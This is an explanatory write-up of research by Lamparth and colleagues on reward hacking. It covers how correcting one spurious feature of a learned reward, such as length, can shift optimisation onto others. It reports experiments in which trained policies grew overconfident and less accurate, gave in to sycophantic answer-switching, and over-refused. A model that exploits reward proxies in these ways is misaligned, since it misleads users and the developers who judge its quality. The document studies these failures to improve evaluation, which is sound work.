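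*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) gives an earlier definition of reward hacking with a similar structure, in which the reward correlates with true quality for a reference policy but the correlation breaks down under optimisation. That definition takes the reward as given, whereas Lamparth and colleagues ask what happens when a developer edits it.

### Removing one feature of two

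Suppose a developer measures several features of each response, φ₁, φ₂ and so on. The reward's linear reliance on them is the set of weights that best reproduces its scores on the audit set:

r(x, y) ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … , with g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

Here φ is the list of features and E is an average over the audit set, so g comes from an ordinary least-squares regression. The single-feature correction subtracts one term:

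corrected r = r − g₁φ₁

On the audit set, the correction sets the weight on feature 1 to exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. A developer who then measures reliance on feature 1 using the same responses will always find that the correction worked.

In an invented example of training, the reward is 0.2 × length + 0.2 × confidence, and β = 0.1. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. In this example, the starting model's longer responses tend to hedge more, so the two features have a correlation of −0.5. If the features follow bell curves, the best policy under the KL penalty shifts their averages as follows.

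| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.1 = +1 | (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.1 = +1 |
| Length term removed | (0 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.1 = −1 | (0.2 − 0.5 × 0) / 0.1 = +2 |

The correction doubles the rise in confidence, although the reward's weight on confidence is still 0.2. The reward for length had favoured long, hedged responses, which partly offset the reward for confidence, and the correction removes that offset.

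Removing the length term can lower accuracy in the same way. If response length and accuracy have a correlation of 0.3, average accuracy falls by 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.1, or 0.6 standard deviations.

If the two features are positively correlated, by contrast, correcting one bias would also weaken the other. Longer responses usually have more headings, and with a correlation of +0.5 and the same weights, removing the length term would reduce the shift in headings from +3 to +2.

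### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained on the original reward with the one trained on the corrected reward. They classify the correction by how true quality changes and whether any untargeted spurious feature changes.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
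| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A feature counts as spurious here if it adds no information about quality once the other features are known. Length often does not count as spurious because it is partly informative, so the classification ignores changes in length.

The classification also doesn't record whether the second feature moved towards or away from what readers prefer, which a developer would want to know. If correcting for length makes headings rarer and improves quality, the result counts as a contaminated success, even though both biases have weakened.

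The outcome can also depend on which audit set the developer used to estimate the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that curves with length, so its slope differs between short and long responses. They used the same reward model and starting model with two audit sets. With audit responses of average length, the estimated weight on length was 1.0, and removing it lowered quality by 0.10. With much shorter audit responses, the estimated weight was −1.4. Subtracting that negative weight increased the reward for length, and quality rose by 0.14 because length and quality were positively correlated in the starting model.

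### What a fixed test can't establish

In their main theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that four situations can lead to four different outcomes even when they have identical values on every measure a developer could calculate from the audit set, including ranking accuracy, win rate and reliance on any feature. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of each audit response.

The proof uses three features, called length, confidence and quality here for illustration. The reward is their sum, and the correction removes length. The features are independent in the audit set, but their correlations differ between four starting models.

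| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | −0.5/β | Slightly below 0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The audit set is the same in every row, so no calculation on it can distinguish the rows. Confidence falls in the two rows where it changes, which is an odd way to illustrate pressure moving to a new bias. Changing the sign of that correlation makes confidence rise instead, and the rest of the proof still works.

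The theorem requires bounded rewards and features, so the proof cuts off the bell curves far from the centre. The theorem also requires that no feature duplicates the others and that each can vary while the others stay fixed. Real text meets the last condition only roughly, because a five-word response, for example, has little room for exclamation marks.

The theorem depends on the audit set differing from the starting model's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who samples from the starting model and knows β can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each response by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes. Still, the theorem is more a reason for caution about test sets taken from elsewhere than a limit on what a developer can learn before training.

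Fixed tests still have some value despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which the RewardBench accuracy of ten reward models predicted how well the resulting policies performed. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

Fixed tests can also miss a change in the scale of the scores, because rescaling doesn't affect ranking accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, removing a length term increases the variance of the scores from 1.25 to 2, because length had been partly cancelling the other features. In training, this wider spread has the same effect as cutting β by about a fifth. Rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread separates the effect of scale from the effect of removing the feature.

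A companion theorem shows that measuring true quality and every spurious feature in responses from both policies is sufficient to determine the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by those quantities. The theorem assumes that the developer has a measure of true quality and a complete list of spurious features, both of which are hard to obtain. The test also works for DPO, because it needs only the two policies and not a separate reward model.

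### A length penalty and wrong answers

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, the algorithm that reinforces responses scoring above the average of a group. The reward was the score from Skywork-V2 Llama 8B minus a length penalty:

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100

They trained policies with λ = 0, 4 and 8 for 600 steps, using four random seeds for each value. They then asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check general ability. The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets for the TriviaQA results.

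| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

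With the strongest penalty, the policy was less accurate and more confident, and its stated confidence was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. None of this happened without a penalty, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models already score confident answers higher. But the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points at λ = 0 to 43 at λ = 8 mostly because accuracy fell. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the extra 19 points, and higher confidence for only 4. Hedging less doesn't obviously make a model get more trivia questions wrong. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, and a penalty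 that was too strong could explain the drop in accuracy equally well. They also didn't measure how often the policies declined to answer, though they consider a rise in refusals unlikely.

There was also little length bias to correct. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average response, although a limit of 256 tokens during training may have held this increase down. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 points per 100 tokens, even though a gap of only 3 points corresponds to a 95% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were within the margin of error. A developer who tuned the penalty might therefore avoid most of the harm, though four seeds are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

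A fall from 56% to 41% would matter a great deal in a deployed assistant, but the interval is wide, so the true size of the fall is uncertain. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It shows that a length penalty can do this kind of damage but not how often it does, and the paper's theory predicts different outcomes for different starting models.

Lamparth and colleagues cite no replication. The closest result they discuss is an experiment in which Miao and colleagues applied the same form of penalty to three other language models. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal rather than overconfidence. Miao and colleagues illustrated the refusals with examples but didn't compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy. Zhiheng Li and colleagues found firmer evidence in image classifiers,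 where correcting reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another.

### Two published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' fitted curve and Fein and colleagues' direction removal, using the same five reward models and best-of-64 sampling that Fein and colleagues used. The fitted curve again removed the link between score and length across prompts but not among responses to the same prompt. The table shows its effect on the selected responses.

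| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate against uncorrected choice | Maths accuracy | Correlation of score and length within maths prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% | 0.297 → 0.015 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% | 0.030 → 0.146 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% | −0.005 → 0.134 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 |
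| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% | 0.022 → 0.112 |

On maths problems, the correction increased all four newer models' preference for length. The effects on quality were mostly small, but the Allen Institute model lost 3.6 points in maths. On AlpacaEval, direction removal hurt that model more than the fitted curve did.

These results show that a correction can appear to work on pooled data but fail in the cases that matter. They don't show that the correction moved the bias to another feature, because the researchers measured only length. The test also used only one strength setting for the fitted curve, although Huang and colleagues let developers adjust it. Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer worked on both the competing correction and this evaluation.

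### Length and sycophancy

Substitution requires features that occur together. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The prompts were Reddit posts by people who asked whether they had behaved badly and were told by other users that they had. Responses that an AI judge classified as endorsing the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after accounting for the model and the post. This makes sense if telling people they were wrong takes more explanation.

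A length penalty might therefore encourage endorsement. But the models also gave separate yes-or-no verdicts on the posters, and lenient verdicts had no reliable link with length (15.0 characters shorter, interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer). The data also contain only one response per model and post, so they can't show how length and endorsement vary among one model's responses to the same prompt, which is the variation that training acts on.

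In the GRPO experiment, sycophancy didn't clearly change. When the user questioned a correct answer, the policies switched to a wrong one 58% of the time at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other. If so, a length correction could reduce sycophancy rather than increase it.

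### Thirty papers and what their authors could answer

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting rewards learned from preferences, and none reported enough to establish a clean success.

- Five had evidence of quality falling in at least one setting. For the methods of Huang and Fein, that evidence comes from the new tests.
- Twelve others, including ODIN, RRM and FiMi-RM, reported better policies but didn't track enough other features.
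- The remaining 13 didn't isolate how the correction affected a policy's quality.

When Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate for summaries fell from about 56% to about 45% at one setting. They described the difference as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each win rate comes from a single training run, so neither conclusion accounts for variation between runs.

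The survey also found corrections that changed a second feature. Crome, the method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points in best-of-n tests, a small increase compared with its gains. *Patterning in Practice* reported a much larger change after giving less weight to training pairs that taught a reward model to rely on style. Some of those pairs had also taught it to prefer a long, helpful answer to a short refusal, and accuracy on one group of easy safety comparisons fell by 44.1 points. The experiment didn't train a policy, so the effect on actual responses is unknown.

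The surveyed researchers could reply that a judge who compares whole responses already takes every feature into account, and that a small rise in confidence may be acceptable if readers prefer the corrected policy overall. This is a good answer when the judge can detect the harm. In the GRPO experiment, however, a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the loss of accuracy on trivia, and judges who like confident answers might reward the rise in confidence instead of flagging it.

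Li and colleagues designed DIR to correct diverse biases. Correcting several features together leaves fewer for the policy to exploit, but checking only a fixed set of responses still doesn't show whether the policy will exploit the features that remain.

They could also object that nobody can meet the full standard, because almost any change to a policy slightly alters some feature. Lamparth and colleagues suggest ignoring changes within the margin of error. But with ten unrelated features and a 5% error rate for each, at least one false alarm would occur about 40% of the time. The researchers accept extra false alarms in exchange for missing fewer real changes.

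Unknown features are a harder problem. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also cite an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy of the same Skywork reward model used in the GRPO experiment, which found ten attributes that the reward model favoured and an AI judge disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A check limited to the three recommended features would miss all of these. Lamparth and colleagues therefore say that such a check can show only that no substitution occurred among the measured features. A broad, independent test of quality is still necessary, and tracking named features mainly helps explain why quality fell or catch changes that the quality test misses.

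### Recommended checks

Lamparth and colleagues ran all their experiments through paid model services or on a single rented GPU, so a basic version of these checks is within reach of most research groups. They recommend that anyone proposing a correction do the following:

- Use the original and corrected rewards for best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, and compare the resulting responses. Report changes in quality and in features the correction didn't target, and judge quality with something other than the reward being tested.
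- Measure reliance on the feature among responses to the same prompt, not just across prompts.
- Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, or rescale them to match.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- Estimate the correction on more than one audit set, such as one labelled by people and one by a language model, and see whether the outcome changes.
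- If quality falls, try removing only part of the feature's effect. If some partial correction improves on the original reward, the full one was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information that the correction removed.
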